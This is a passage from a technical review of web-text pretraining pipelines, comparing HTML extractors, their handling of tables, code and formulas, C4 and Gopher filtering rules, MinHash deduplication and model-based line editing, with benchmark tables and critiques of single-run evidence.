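The CORE scores in the table are too close to rank the corpora. On MMLU, the model trained on the largest combined corpus scored over three points higher than the one trained on the resiliparse corpus of nearly the same size. This supports the team's view that using more extractors to find good pages is better than accepting worse pages from one extractor. However, the comparison uses single runs, and both models scored lower on MMLU than the one trained on the original, smaller corpus.

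Every corpus in the table was large enough to train a model without repeating any text, so the test could show that the additional pages did no harm but gave them little chance to help. The team therefore also trained models with 1.4 billion parameters for five times as long as before, on corpora made from progressively smaller parts of the crawl. The models had to read the same text many times:

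| Part of the crawl used | resiliparse: repetitions | resiliparse: CORE | Three extractors: repetitions | Three extractors: CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.6 | 33.9 | 2.1 | 33.8 |
| Half | 7.2 | 32.7 | 4.2 | 34.3 |
| A third | 11.2 | 33.1 | 6.3 | 33.8 |
| A quarter | 15.0 | 30.8 | 8.7 | 33.5 |

The combined corpus made no difference when text was plentiful but raised scores by 2.7 points when text was scarcest. The trend is uneven, since resiliparse scored higher with a third of the crawl than with half of it, presumably by chance. But the result fits other evidence that repeating text has diminishing returns, and it matters most to developers who have already used most of the good text they can find.

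The method adds work because the developer has to run three extractors and filter three versions of every page. The team did not try to find the best set of extractors. They suggest that adding another extractor of similar design might add little, while a very different one, such as a neural extractor, might add many more pages.

### Whether a better extractor raises scores

Ma and colleagues report that replacing trafilatura with MinerU-HTML, a neural extractor, was enough by itself to improve a model's average benchmark score. They ran both extractors on two Common Crawl snapshots from 2023 and applied the same language filter, rules, blocklists and deduplication to each output. This left 372 billion tokens from MinerU-HTML and 317 billion from trafilatura. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on 62 billion tokens from each corpus. Over 13 benchmarks, the model trained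 on MinerU-HTML's text averaged 50.82% and the other averaged 49.74%.

About three-quarters of the gap came from general-knowledge tasks such as MMLU and ARC, where the difference was 1.93 points. On reasoning and reading comprehension it was under half a point. Ma and colleagues also report that their model beat one trained on FineWeb by 5.69 points on reading comprehension, which they attribute to better-preserved document structure. The extractor can't be the main reason, because FineWeb's text also came from trafilatura, and their own trafilatura version did almost as well on those tasks as their main model, 42.02% against 42.37%.

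Liu and colleagues, from the same laboratory, report a pretraining comparison with the same averages, 50.82% and 49.74%. It is almost certainly the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

#### Comparing the gap with chance variation

Ma and colleagues published no repeated runs, but they published scores for 15 checkpoints during training. MinerU-HTML was ahead at 14 of them. Its average lead was 0.66 percentage points, and its final lead of 1.08 was among the largest. Near the end of training, its average score went from 50.43% to 49.61% and then to 50.64%, changes nearly as large as the final gap between the extractors. The 14 leads are also weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because all the checkpoints come from the same two runs. A run that gets a lucky start or a lucky sample of documents can stay ahead for a long time.

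The repeated runs in *Beyond a Single Extractor* give a rough yardstick. If single runs have standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.2:

√(0.7² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.2

A one-point gap between single runs is well within that range. With this much variation, a team would need about six runs per extractor for a one-point gap to reach twice its standard error. The 2024 gap between WET text and the dedicated extractors was 3.4 to 3.8 points, about three times the standard deviation. Penedo and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with two runs of each kind.

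This measure is only a rough guide to Ma and colleagues' result, because it comes from three runs per extractor, on other benchmarks and with less training. CORE's centring also enlarges differences, turning one point of plain accuracy on a two-option task into two centred points. Ma and colleagues averaged plain accuracy, which probably varies less. Their gap may well be real, but a single pair of runs can't establish it.

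Results can vary for larger models too. At about 7 billion parameters, the second round of deduplication in *Beyond a Single Extractor* raised the score for one combined corpus by 2.8 points and lowered it for the other by 1.3. The two corpora contained the same pages and differed only in which extractor's text they used for pages shared between extractors. The team couldn't say whether chance or some interaction caused the opposite results, and acknowledged that it hadn't fully assessed variation at this size.

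#### A test where trafilatura won

Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, compared trafilatura and resiliparse with Apex, an extractor of their own that scores parts of a page by text density, link density and depth in the HTML. They ran all three on 10,000 WARC files and trained a model with 530 million parameters on 10.6 billion tokens of each output:

| Extractor | English tokens | Average score | Processing time |
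|---|---|---|---|
| trafilatura | 35.5 billion | 43.3% | 47.3 hours |
| Apex | 54.0 billion | 41.2% | 4.3 hours |
| resiliparse | 54.6 billion | 40.9% | 6.6 hours |

trafilatura beat the team's own tool by about two points. They chose Apex anyway, because it was eleven times as fast and left about half as much text again. A result that goes against the authors' own product deserves some credit, but it also comes from single runs. The team used one fixed random seed and promised estimates of the variation in a later version. Their figures for Apex's yield don't agree either: an appendix gives 57.9 billion English tokens for the same number of files from the same snapshot.

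The model in this test was trained on text that had not yet gone through the main filters. Gowtham and colleagues also report that their earlier jusText-based pipeline outperformed DCLM's right after extraction but lost most of its lead after heuristic filtering. They attribute this to their overly aggressive filtering rules. A simpler explanation is that filters remove many of a weaker extractor's mistakes.

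The other studies fit this explanation. In *FLUX*, trafilatura led resiliparse by 2.4 points before filtering. Its lead was 0.4 points in Li and colleagues' test, after RefinedWeb's rules, and 0.3 points in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, after the full recipe with a quality classifier. The three numbers aren't strictly comparable because the models and benchmarks differed, but they suggest that comparing extractors before filtering overstates the benefit left at the end of the pipeline. Ma and colleagues used heuristic rules but no quality classifier, and they leave that combination to future work, so MinerU-HTML's advantage could shrink further in a pipeline like DCLM's.

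### What a model learns about particular sites

Changing the extractor could considerably change what a model knows about individual sites without changing its average scores. Because a site's pages usually share a template, an extractor that misreads one page is likely to misread thousands of others in the same way. *Beyond a Single Extractor* pooled the surviving pages from all three versions and grouped them by domain. Among domains with at least 50 pages, 26.7% had at least 60% of their pages come from a single extractor, and 7.6% had at least 80%.

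A developer who picks a different extractor would lose most of the text from such a domain without deciding to. The loss might not matter for a news story that many other sites also covered, but it is more likely to matter for the website of a local history society or the support forum for an obscure machine, because their information may not appear on any other site.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether models learn fewer facts as a result. CORE and MMLU can't show this because they mostly cover school subjects, common sense and widely known facts. The general-knowledge gain in Ma and colleagues' experiment was also on questions of this kind. A direct test would compare models trained on each version of the corpus, using questions whose answers appear only in domains that only one extractor captures. It would need several training runs per version, and probably models larger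 than 1.4 billion parameters, because small models retain few facts that appear only once or twice in their training data.

The same test could check for unwanted knowledge. *Beyond a Single Extractor* warns that combining extractors may also bring in personal information, copyrighted text or toxic pages that a single extractor would have missed.

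## Tables, code and formulas lost in extraction

Resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText score about the same on benchmarks that consist mostly of questions in ordinary prose. They differ much more on pages whose meaning depends on layout. A number in a table means little without its row and column, Python code needs its indentation, and x² becomes x2 if the extractor drops the superscript.

### How each kind of structure breaks

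Suppose the ferry company's page ends with this table, just above the footer:

```html
<table>
  <tr><th>Season</th><th>Sailings</th><th>Fare</th></tr>
  <tr><td>Summer</td><td>6</td><td>£12</td></tr>
  <tr><td>Winter</td><td>2</td><td>£9</td></tr>
</table>
```

resiliparse normally puts each row on its own line, with white space between the cells:

```
Season Sailings Fare
Summer 6 £12
Winter 2 £9
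```

trafilatura converts the table to Markdown:

```
| Season | Sailings | Fare |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 6 | £12 |
| Winter | 2 | £9 |
```

jusText outputs nothing, because the short cells lie between a good paragraph and a bad footer. If the table stood between two long paragraphs, jusText would keep the cells but lose the division into rows.

*Beyond a Single Extractor* shows how two extractors damaged a table of moves from a Pokémon wiki. resiliparse kept the rows but gave one move's power and accuracy as "08080 09090%" instead of 80 and 90%, presumably because it joined hidden sorting numbers to the visible ones. trafilatura kept the column headings but lost nearly all the contents.

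Code has similar problems. Take this function:

```python
def fare(age):
    if age < 16:
        price = 6
    else:
        price = 12
    print("Ferry fare:", price)
```

resiliparse usually keeps the line breaks and indentation. trafilatura often collapses them:

```
def fare(age): if age < 16: price = 6 else: price = 12 print("Ferry fare:", price)
```

This is no longer valid Python, and a reader can't tell whether the program prints every fare or only the adult one. jusText removes the function, which is over 70 characters long and has hardly any stopwords. In a real blog post in the same collection, jusText deleted a program but kept the sentence after it, which begins "The above code will work".

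Formulas are harder because web pages store them in many ways. Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023), in *OpenWebMath*, found that most pages with formulas use MathJax, a script that runs in the visitor's browser and turns LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, into displayed equations. Page authors usually put the LaTeX between dollar signs. Common Crawl stores the page as it was before the script ran, so an extractor has to work out which dollar signs mark formulas and which mark prices. Other pages show formulas as images, with the LaTeX only in the image's address or description, so an extractor that drops images removes the formula from the sentence.

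### How much structure each extractor keeps

Ma and colleagues measured these losses on 545 pages from WebMainBench that are rich in tables, code or formulas. For code and formulas, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn the extracted version into the human-marked one:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer version

For tables, they used a similar measure that compares the arrangement of rows and cells.

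| Extractor | Code | Formulas | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU-HTML | 0.909 | 0.940 | 0.739 |
| trafilatura | 0.131 | 0.611 | 0.341 |
| resiliparse | 0.064 | 0.678 | 0.023 |

Lost indentation alone can't explain the very low scores. Collapsing the ferry function onto one line takes 28 edits out of 110 characters, which still leaves a similarity of about 0.75. An average of 0.131 means many code blocks scored close to zero, either because their text was missing or because nothing marked it as code.

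The second explanation probably accounts for much of resiliparse's result. Ma and colleagues note that resiliparse often omits the Markdown symbols that mark a code block in the human-marked text. When they compared the words on all WebMainBench pages containing code, MinerU-HTML scored 0.837, resiliparse 0.647 and trafilatura 0.601. The scores in the table above also depend on formatting, so they exaggerate MinerU-HTML's lead.

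### Training on pages with tables

*Beyond a Single Extractor* tested whether these differences affect models, using pages with substantial data tables. The tables had to have a header and a consistent number of columns, and a fastText classifier excluded product lists, forum indexes and similar pages. Selecting the pages from the HTML, before running any extractor, avoided favouring one of the tools. resiliparse produced 62 billion tokens from these pages, trafilatura 59 billion and jusText 21 billion.

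The team then trained models with about 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, 20% from the table pages and 80% from DCLM-Baseline. They tested the models on 100 questions from WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, with each table written in seven formats.

| Extractor for the table pages | WikiTableQuestions |
|---|---|
| resiliparse | 11.9 |
| trafilatura | 3.7 |
| jusText | 1.6 |
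| No table pages, twice the training | 1.1 |

With only 100 different questions, a score of 11.9 has a standard error of about 3 points, so the small gap between trafilatura and jusText may be due to chance. Resiliparse's lead is more dependable because it also scored far above the others when table pages made up 10% or 50% of the training text.

The reason for the lead is less clear. The model trained on resiliparse's text did best even when the test tables were in Markdown, the format trafilatura produces, so familiarity with the test format can't explain the result. Missing cells are a plausible cause, but the team couldn't rule out other differences, such as how the extractors treat the text around a table.

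#### Repairing a finished model

The team also tried to repair DCLM-7B, an existing model trained mainly on DCLM-Baseline, using a version that can read about 8,000 tokens at once. Its general scores were close to Meta's Llama 3 8B, but it scored only 5.0 on WikiTableQuestions, against 29.3 for Llama. The team repeated the last stage of the model's training, replacing 20% of the text with table pages extracted by resiliparse, then averaged the parameters of the new and original models in different proportions.

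| Model | WikiTableQuestions | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.3 | 56.5 | 66.2 |
| DCLM-7B, original | 5.0 | 56.0 | 63.7 |
| DCLM-7B, retrained with table pages | 22.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| Average: 85% retrained, 15% original | 22.4 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| Average: 80% retrained, 20% original | 18.8 | 56.1 | 63.0 |

Retraining closed 73% of the gap to Llama but lowered the model's scores by 2.3 points on CORE and 1.4 on MMLU. Averaging with 15% of the original model recovered most of the CORE loss and kept nearly all the improvement on tables.

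DCLM-7B's original web text had also come from resiliparse, so an extractor that keeps tables is not enough to teach a model to use them. Enough pages with tables must also pass the later filters, or the developer has to add them separately.

### Training on pages with code

For the code experiment, the team similarly selected pages with blocks of program code, such as tutorials and documentation, and extracted them in three ways. The training text was 25% code pages, 25% source code from Stack v2 (a collection drawn mostly from GitHub) and 50% general web text. For comparison, they trained a model with additional general web text in place of the code pages.

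Some models trained from scratch on 276 billion tokens. Others started from a DCLM-7B checkpoint that had already seen 2 trillion tokens, and only their last 200 billion tokens of training differed. The test was HumanEval, in which a model completes short programs, with 164 problems in each of five programming languages.

| Extractor for the code pages | HumanEval, last stage changed | CORE, last stage changed | HumanEval, from scratch | CORE, from scratch |
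|---|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 25.0 | 54.7 | 18.1 | 44.0 |
| trafilatura | 24.0 | 54.3 | 18.6 | 43.0 |
| jusText | 21.4 | 54.0 | 16.1 | 40.4 |
| No code pages | 22.5 | 55.4 | 18.9 | 47.4 |

In both cases, adding code pages extracted with jusText gave a worse result than leaving code pages out. This makes sense if jusText removed most of the code, because a quarter of the training text would then have been largely explanations of missing programs instead of more varied web text. The gaps are only 1.1 and 2.8 points and come from single runs.

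On Python, the model trained on trafilatura's text beat the one trained on resiliparse's by 1.3 points in one setting and 2.7 in the other. Indentation matters most in Python, so these results don't support the team's suggestion that resiliparse's better white space helps in languages where line breaks and indentation matter. Stack v2 may have supplied enough well-formatted code to make up for the white space trafilatura lost.

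### Formulas and mathematical ability

OpenWebMath was an early attempt to keep formulas on a large scale. It built its extractor on Resiliparse because Common Crawl's WET files mishandled LaTeX and jusText discarded sections containing mathematics. The extractor checks each page for MathJax, identifies the symbols that mark formulas there, and also recovers LaTeX from images and special tags. The resulting corpus has 14.7 billion tokens.

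A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on OpenWebMath answered 5.6% of easy algebra questions correctly. A model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from The Pile, a general corpus, answered 2.8% correctly, and one trained on 300 billion tokens of The Pile answered 3.9%. But on a set of arithmetic problems, the model trained on 300 billion tokens did best. These comparisons mostly show the value of training on mathematical pages. Paster and colleagues had the resources to run their pipeline only once, so they didn't train a comparison model on the same pages with badly extracted formulas.

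Quality filters tend to remove pages whose formulas were garbled in extraction, so the finished corpus can look clean even though whole websites of good mathematics are missing.

Later projects changed the extraction method again. *MegaMath* (2025) rewrote formulas inside the HTML before running a conventional extractor. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) instead used lynx, a text-only browser, to preserve the layout of equations and code. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model, then removed the boilerplate and converted the formulas to LaTeX.

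The team applied this method to pages listed in earlier mathematical corpora, including OpenWebMath, MegaMath and FineMath, which had reused OpenWebMath's extraction pipeline. To compare the corpora, they took a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on another 300 billion tokens, 30% of them from one mathematical corpus:

| Corpus | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
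|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 34.2 | 76.4 | 33.5 | 52.2 | 37.6 |
| MegaMath-Web | 31.6 | 78.2 | 32.3 | 53.1 | 38.9 |
| FineMath-3+ | 34.6 | 79.5 | 34.2 | 57.6 | 29.2 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 44.2 | 80.1 | 37.2 | 56.2 | 43.5 |

The gain is nearly 10 points on MATH, a set of competition problems full of notation, but under one point on GSM8K, a set of school problems told in words. Extracting formulas better should produce this pattern.

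The other three columns are programming tests. The corpus's largest advertised gain, 14.3 points over FineMath, is on MBPP+, a stricter version of MBPP. FineMath's model did slightly better on the original MBPP, so the gain probably reflects the test more than programming ability. The three-point gain on HumanEval+ is more believable. Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ contains about 4.3 million documents with code snippets. In one of the team's sample pages, a blog post about matrix multiplication, the three older corpora kept the words that introduce a program but lost the program, while Nemotron-CC-Math kept Java code.

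The corpora also differed in how often they were repeated and whether their text was rewritten. Training used 90 billion mathematical tokens, which required about six passes through OpenWebMath and nearly three through FineMath-3+, but no repetition of Nemotron-CC-Math-3+. Phi-4 had also corrected errors and rephrased sentences in the Nemotron corpus. The 10-point gain on MATH is therefore good evidence for the whole method, but nobody has measured how much of it comes from the formulas. Nvidia has since included the corpus in the pretraining data for a released model, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025).

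### Plain text or Markdown

An extractor that finds a heading or table can mark it in Markdown or output it as plain text. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) argues that most corpora acquired their format by accident. FineWeb's developers, for example, ran trafilatura without choosing an output format, and trafilatura's default leaves headings unmarked but adds markers to lists.

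For Llama 3, Meta deliberately removed all Markdown markers but processed pages with mathematics and code separately to preserve their structure. Its report, which Freeburg quotes, calls Markdown "harmful to the performance" of a model trained mainly on web data, compared with plain text. The quoted passage gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how large the harm was or whether it would apply to other corpora.

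Other developers have used Markdown. Paster and colleagues randomly mixed it with plain text to make OpenWebMath more varied. Ma and colleagues used it throughout, and their model still scored slightly higher than the one trained on trafilatura's text. Marin's *Dataset Card* describes Markdown versions of Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and scientific papers that preserve tables, code or LaTeX, but reports no comparison with plain text.

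Freeburg tested five trained models with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters by changing the headings in their input text. Deleting a heading made the prose after it harder to predict, but writing the heading in a different notation made no measurable difference. This suggests that losing a heading matters more than losing its Markdown symbol. It doesn't contradict Meta's finding, which concerns training data rather than the input to a trained model. Settling whether the markers matter in training would require training models on the same extracted content with and without them.

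### Why general benchmarks hid these effects

Su and colleagues judged Nemotron-CC on ten tasks of common sense, reading and general knowledge. Ma and colleagues used thirteen similar tasks. None of these tasks focuses on reading a data table or writing a program, and MMLU's mathematics questions are a small part of one benchmark. Su and colleagues also kept 27% of every training mix for other material, including code, papers and books, which could make up for some of what jusText dropped from web pages.

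Relying on general benchmarks can lead developers to leave out pages that improve a model's coding. The code pages from resiliparse raised the HumanEval score by 2.5 points in the last stage of training but lowered scores on two general benchmarks, CORE by 0.7 and MMLU by 1.6.

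## Rules that delete lines, documents and repeated text

Extracted text still contains error messages, spam and leftover menus. Heuristic rules remove much of this material with little compute, but they use only surface features, so they can easily delete a poem along with the menus if both have short lines without full stops.

### C4's rules for lines and pages

Google's researchers wrote the C4 rules to clean WET text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* lists them:

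- Keep only lines that have at least three words and end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark.
- Delete any line with the word "Javascript", because many pages tell visitors to switch it on.
- Drop the whole page if it contains a curly bracket, the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a word from a banned list.
- Drop the page if it has fewer than five sentences.
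- If the same three sentences in a row occur more than once in the corpus, keep one copy.

C4 also deletes lines that look like legal notices. NVIDIA's data toolkit still includes a list of phrases for this purpose, such as "terms of use", "privacy policy" and "uses cookies".

Here is an invented page from a ferry café's blog:

```
Notes from the ferry café
Every spring I make nettle soup for the first crossing.
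The harbour sleeps beneath the rain,
The gulls complain, the ropes go slack,
A lantern swings and swings again
Until the morning brings us back.
Nettle soup
200 g nettle tops
1 onion, chopped
1 litre vegetable stock
Simmer for ten minutes, then blend.
This script scales the recipe for a full boat:
function scale(grams, people) {
  return grams * people / 4;
}
It needs JavaScript, so it will not run in older readers.
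Wear gloves when you pick the nettles.
The soup keeps for two days.
Read our privacy policy.
```

The C4 rules reduce it to this:

```
Every spring I make nettle soup for the first crossing.
Until the morning brings us back.
Simmer for ten minutes, then blend.
Wear gloves when you pick the nettles.
The soup keeps for two days.
```

C4 deletes three of the poem's four lines, all the ingredients and the whole program. Five sentences remain, which is the minimum C4 accepts, so it would have dropped the whole page without the sentence about gloves.

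According to the paper's description, the page should have been removed anyway because it contains a curly bracket. But a version of the cleaning code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, checks how each line ends before it looks for brackets. The line that opens the program ends in a bracket instead of a full stop, so the code deletes that line before the bracket can cause the page to be removed.

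Later corpora used narrower line rules. *CulturaX* (2023) deletes a line of JavaScript from its multilingual corpus only if it is the only such line in the document and contains at least two different JavaScript keywords. Its developers assumed that a document with more code was probably a programming tutorial. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) removes short lines only at the start and end of a document, where menus and footers usually are. This would protect the ingredients in the middle of the café's page, but a single long line at the very top and bottom of a page stops the rule from removing anything.

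For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues looked for unwanted lines that trafilatura had left in. They deleted lines that were mostly capitals, only numbers, a single word or a counter such as "3 likes", and cut phrases such as "Read more..." from short lines. They dropped a document if the affected lines contained more than 5% of its words.

### Gopher's rules for whole documents

DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model never edit a document. They either keep it whole or remove it. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives the thresholds:

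| Measurement | Document removed if |
|---|---|
| Length | Under 50 or over 100,000 words |
| Mean word length | Under 3 or over 10 characters |
| Hash signs or ellipses | More than 0.1 per word |
| Lines starting with a bullet point | More than 90% |
| Lines ending in an ellipsis | More than 30% |
| Words containing a letter | Under 80% |
| Common words | Fewer than two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have", "with" |
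| Repeated lines or paragraphs | Over 30% of all lines or paragraphs, or over 20% of characters |
| Most frequent phrase of two, three or four words | Over 20%, 18% or 16% of characters |
| All repeated phrases of five to ten words | Over 15% of characters for five words, falling to 10% for ten |

The café's page passes all these tests, so Gopher's rules would keep the poem, the ingredients and the program. A song might not pass. If it has three four-line verses and repeats a four-line chorus after each one, 8 of its 24 lines (33%) are copies of earlier lines, which is just over the limit.

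DeepMind's team tested the rules by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 5 GB samples of text. Adding the rules greatly improved the models' predictions on all three test sets, which included news summaries and passages from books. Deduplication improved the predictions further. The team added the rules as a group, so the comparison can't show whether each one is useful.

Pipelines still use these rules. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) applies them early, and its removal figures suggest that some tests remove far more than others. The limits on repeated phrases of five to ten words remove 13% of the starting pool, while the limits on the most frequent short phrase remove 0.3%.

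### Testing the C4 rules one at a time

By 2024, C4 was old and fairly small, but models trained on it still beat models trained on early versions of FineWeb at HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation of a text. Penedo and colleagues therefore applied C4's rules to text from the 2019 crawl that C4 came from, after filtering the text with Gopher's rules and deduplicating it.

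With all the rules applied, the new models matched the HellaSwag scores of models trained on C4. The end-punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single rule but removed about 30% of the tokens. The curly-bracket and word-length rules gave small gains and removed 2.8% and 4.3% of the tokens, respectively. The other rules each removed under 0.5%, so the team did not test them separately. The team chose to apply every rule except the end-punctuation rule, because this combination did better than the end-punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7% of the tokens.

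HellaSwag's answers are mostly ordinary prose, which may partly explain why a rule that keeps only punctuated sentences helped so much. The rules might have ranked differently on a test of recipes or programs.

Leaving out the end-punctuation rule can cause the curly-bracket rule to delete whole pages that contain code. In the café's page, the line that opens the program now stays in, and its curly bracket triggers the deletion of the page. FineWeb's documentation warns that the corpus probably contains little code and advises users to add some from other sources.

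### Deduplication as a way of cleaning

Deduplication can remove boilerplate that no rule covers. In the simplest method, a program computes a short numerical fingerprint, called a hash, for every line or paragraph and deletes any whose hash it has seen before. A cookie notice that appears on a million pages is then kept only once. The program also deletes repeats of ordinary lines that many people write, such as "Preheat the oven to 180 degrees", so every recipe after the first with that line is missing a step.

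Documents that differ by a few words need a looser comparison. Most pipelines use MinHash, which treats a document as a set of overlapping word sequences, five words long in FineWeb. The similarity *s* of two documents is the share of their combined sequences that appears in both. Comparing every pair of documents directly would take far too long, so the program hashes each sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest hash value. Two documents have the same smallest value with probability *s*.

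FineWeb repeats this with 112 different hash functions and divides the results into 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as copies if all 8 numbers match in at least one group:

probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance of a match is 5% for two documents with a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85. The program links matching documents into clusters and keeps one at random from each.

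#### When deduplication kept the worse text

Penedo and colleagues first applied MinHash across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, working backwards from the newest. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text, because the program compared them with everything newer. This left 4 trillion of about 36 trillion tokens. Models trained on this text did little better than models trained without deduplication, and much worse than models trained on RefinedWeb.

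To find out why, the team examined a snapshot from 2013. Deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team deduplicated the removed text by itself, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on those tokens and another on the kept text. The model trained on the kept text did worse. When the researchers read samples, they found that the kept text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text.

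A likely reason is that good pages tend to stay online. Common Crawl collects them every year, so deduplication removes their 2013 copies, which match newer ones. A spam page that was online for a month has no later copy to match, so it stays. The good pages were still in the corpus, in newer snapshots, but each now appeared only once, as the spam pages did.

The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, and models trained on the result performed as well as those trained on RefinedWeb. With this method, a page that appears in 50 snapshots can appear in the corpus 50 times, which gives long-lived pages more weight. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing huge clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can harm performance.

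They also tried lighter methods across all the snapshots, starting from the 20 trillion tokens that were left after deduplicating each snapshot separately:

| Method | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| Keep one page per web address | 71.5% |
| Keep one copy of each line | 77.8% |
| Keep one copy of each line of at least ten words, then drop documents with under three sentences | 85% |
| Keep one copy of each run of three lines | 80.9% |

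All of these methods made the models worse. This is evidence against matching lines across a whole archive, but the team didn't test matching them within a single snapshot.

Deduplicating across snapshots can still work if a pipeline sorts the remaining text by quality. Su and colleagues did both for Nemotron-CC, so developers using the corpus can give the spam less weight or leave it out.

#### Pages made from the same template

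MinHash misses pages that share a template but differ in their details, such as salary calculators for each US state. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of such pages. To find them, the team compares documents by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Deduplicating this way removed another 19.4% of documents after MinHash, and models trained without the step scored lower.

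Embeddings also produce wrong matches between specialist texts that share a vocabulary. The team therefore deletes a document only if it matches several others. Among pairs with a similarity of at least 0.99, this reduced the share of wrong matches from 37.5% to 28%.

### Rules learned from a bad corpus

The failed deduplication gave the FineWeb team a useful pair of corpora, one good and one bad, from the same 2013 snapshot. The team had deduplicated the good one by itself, and the bad one was what remained after they deduplicated the snapshot against all the newer ones.

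Penedo and colleagues computed over 50 statistics for every document in both corpora, such as average line length and the share of repeated lines. For each statistic, they plotted the two distributions and looked for a range of values that was more common in the bad corpus. For example, documents in which under 12% of lines end in punctuation were much more common there, so 12% became a candidate threshold.

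This produced 16 candidate rules, which the team tested on text from the 2019 crawl. The table shows a selection:

| Document kept if | Average benchmark score | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 12% of lines end in punctuation | 42.85 | 10.1% |
| At least 12% of lines end in punctuation, or none do | 42.72 | 5.8% |
| Few characters are in repeated lines | 42.78 | 12.5% |
| At most 67% of lines have under 30 characters | 42.65 | 3.4% |
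| Frequent short phrases stay under stricter limits than Gopher's | 42.58 | 56.7% |
| Lines average at least five words | 42.39 | 0.8% |

The team adopted the first, third and fourth rules in the table. The limit for repeated lines is unclear, because the main text gives 10% of characters and the appendix gives 1%. Penedo and colleagues used 10% in FineWeb2, half of Gopher's 20% limit.

FineWeb applies its punctuation rule to the whole document, so it would keep the café's page intact, while C4's rule would delete most of the page's lines. When bpwl0121 asked about the choice in a Hugging Face discussion titled *why do you apply "All filters except the (very destructive) terminal_punct"*, the FineWeb team replied that its own rule scored 0.428 against 0.425 for C4's and removed less text.

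A gap of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance, and so could most of the differences in the table. One rule removed over half the corpus and another under 1%, yet their scores differ by only 0.2 points. Choosing the best of 16 candidates also tends to favour rules that scored well by chance. The advantage in token yield is much more certain, since a rule that removes 10% of the text instead of 30% leaves more to train on.

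### Exempting documents that score well

Su and colleagues asked whether a pipeline still needs such rules once it has a quality classifier. Their existing filters combined the C4 and Gopher rules with a perplexity filter, which removes text that is improbable under a simple statistical model of Wikipedia and books. On 13 snapshots, these filters removed 18.1% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated as high quality and, based on the team's token counts, about 24% of the other tokens. If the classifier is roughly right, the filters were only slightly better than random deletion at removing bad text.

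The team then trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each, all using text from jusText:

| Filters applied to | MMLU | Average of other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| No documents | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| Only documents with low scores | 57.5 | 60.6 |

Exempting the high-scoring documents kept 22% more high-quality text. It raised the MMLU score by 3.4 points and made almost no difference on the other tasks, so the results show no sign that the exemption did harm. However, each setup was run only once, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fixed rules from that of the perplexity filter.

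Li, Zhou and colleagues used DeepMind's rules for CuraWeb but relaxed them. They argue that DeepMind set the thresholds for general web text, so requiring 80% of words to contain a letter removes pages full of formulas. They lowered that threshold to 26%, halved the minimum length to 25 words and allowed nearly four times as many symbols. They also dropped five rules, including the limits on bullet points and ellipses. They don't apply any of the rules to documents that a small model labels as mathematics, science or code.

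The relaxed rules kept 87.3% of 39.1 billion documents, compared with 32.6% under the old thresholds. This increase can't by itself prove that the old rules discarded too much useful text, as the team says it does. A model that scores writing quality then removed about a third of the documents that the relaxed rules had kept. A comparison of the full system with filtering by rules alone provides better evidence. Benchmark scores were similar, but the full system kept about twice as much high-quality text.

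### Editing individual lines with a model

A small language model can judge each line in context instead of applying the same rule everywhere. *UltraX* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to write short editing instructions, which an ordinary program carries out. The instructions can keep or remove a whole document, delete a range of lines, replace text within a line or insert a new line. This takes much less computation than having a model rewrite every page, and developers can inspect each change.

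To create training examples, the team had a large language model clean sample pages. A program then matched the lines of each page with those in its cleaned version and converted the differences into instructions for the small model to learn.

The team tested the method on five corpora by training models with about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of original text or the edited version of it. They also tested ProX-C, an earlier editing method that can delete and replace text but not insert it:

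| Corpus | Original | ProX-C | UltraX | Tokens removed by UltraX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 45.08 | 45.05 | 46.14 | 8.5% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 43.09 | 43.47 | 43.98 | 19.9% |
| AICC | 41.63 | 42.15 | 42.43 | 33.2% |
| Ultra-FineWeb | 47.45 | 47.28 | 48.14 | 3.8% |
| FineWeb-ProX-Doc | 46.89 | 47.19 | 47.93 | 3.4% |

Each gain over the original text is about a point or less and comes from a single run, but five gains out of five would be unlikely by chance alone. UltraX also removed a third of AICC, the corpus that Ma and colleagues extracted with MinerU-HTML. Even a careful extractor apparently leaves a lot for later steps to clean, or UltraX deletes some of the content that MinerU-HTML recovered.

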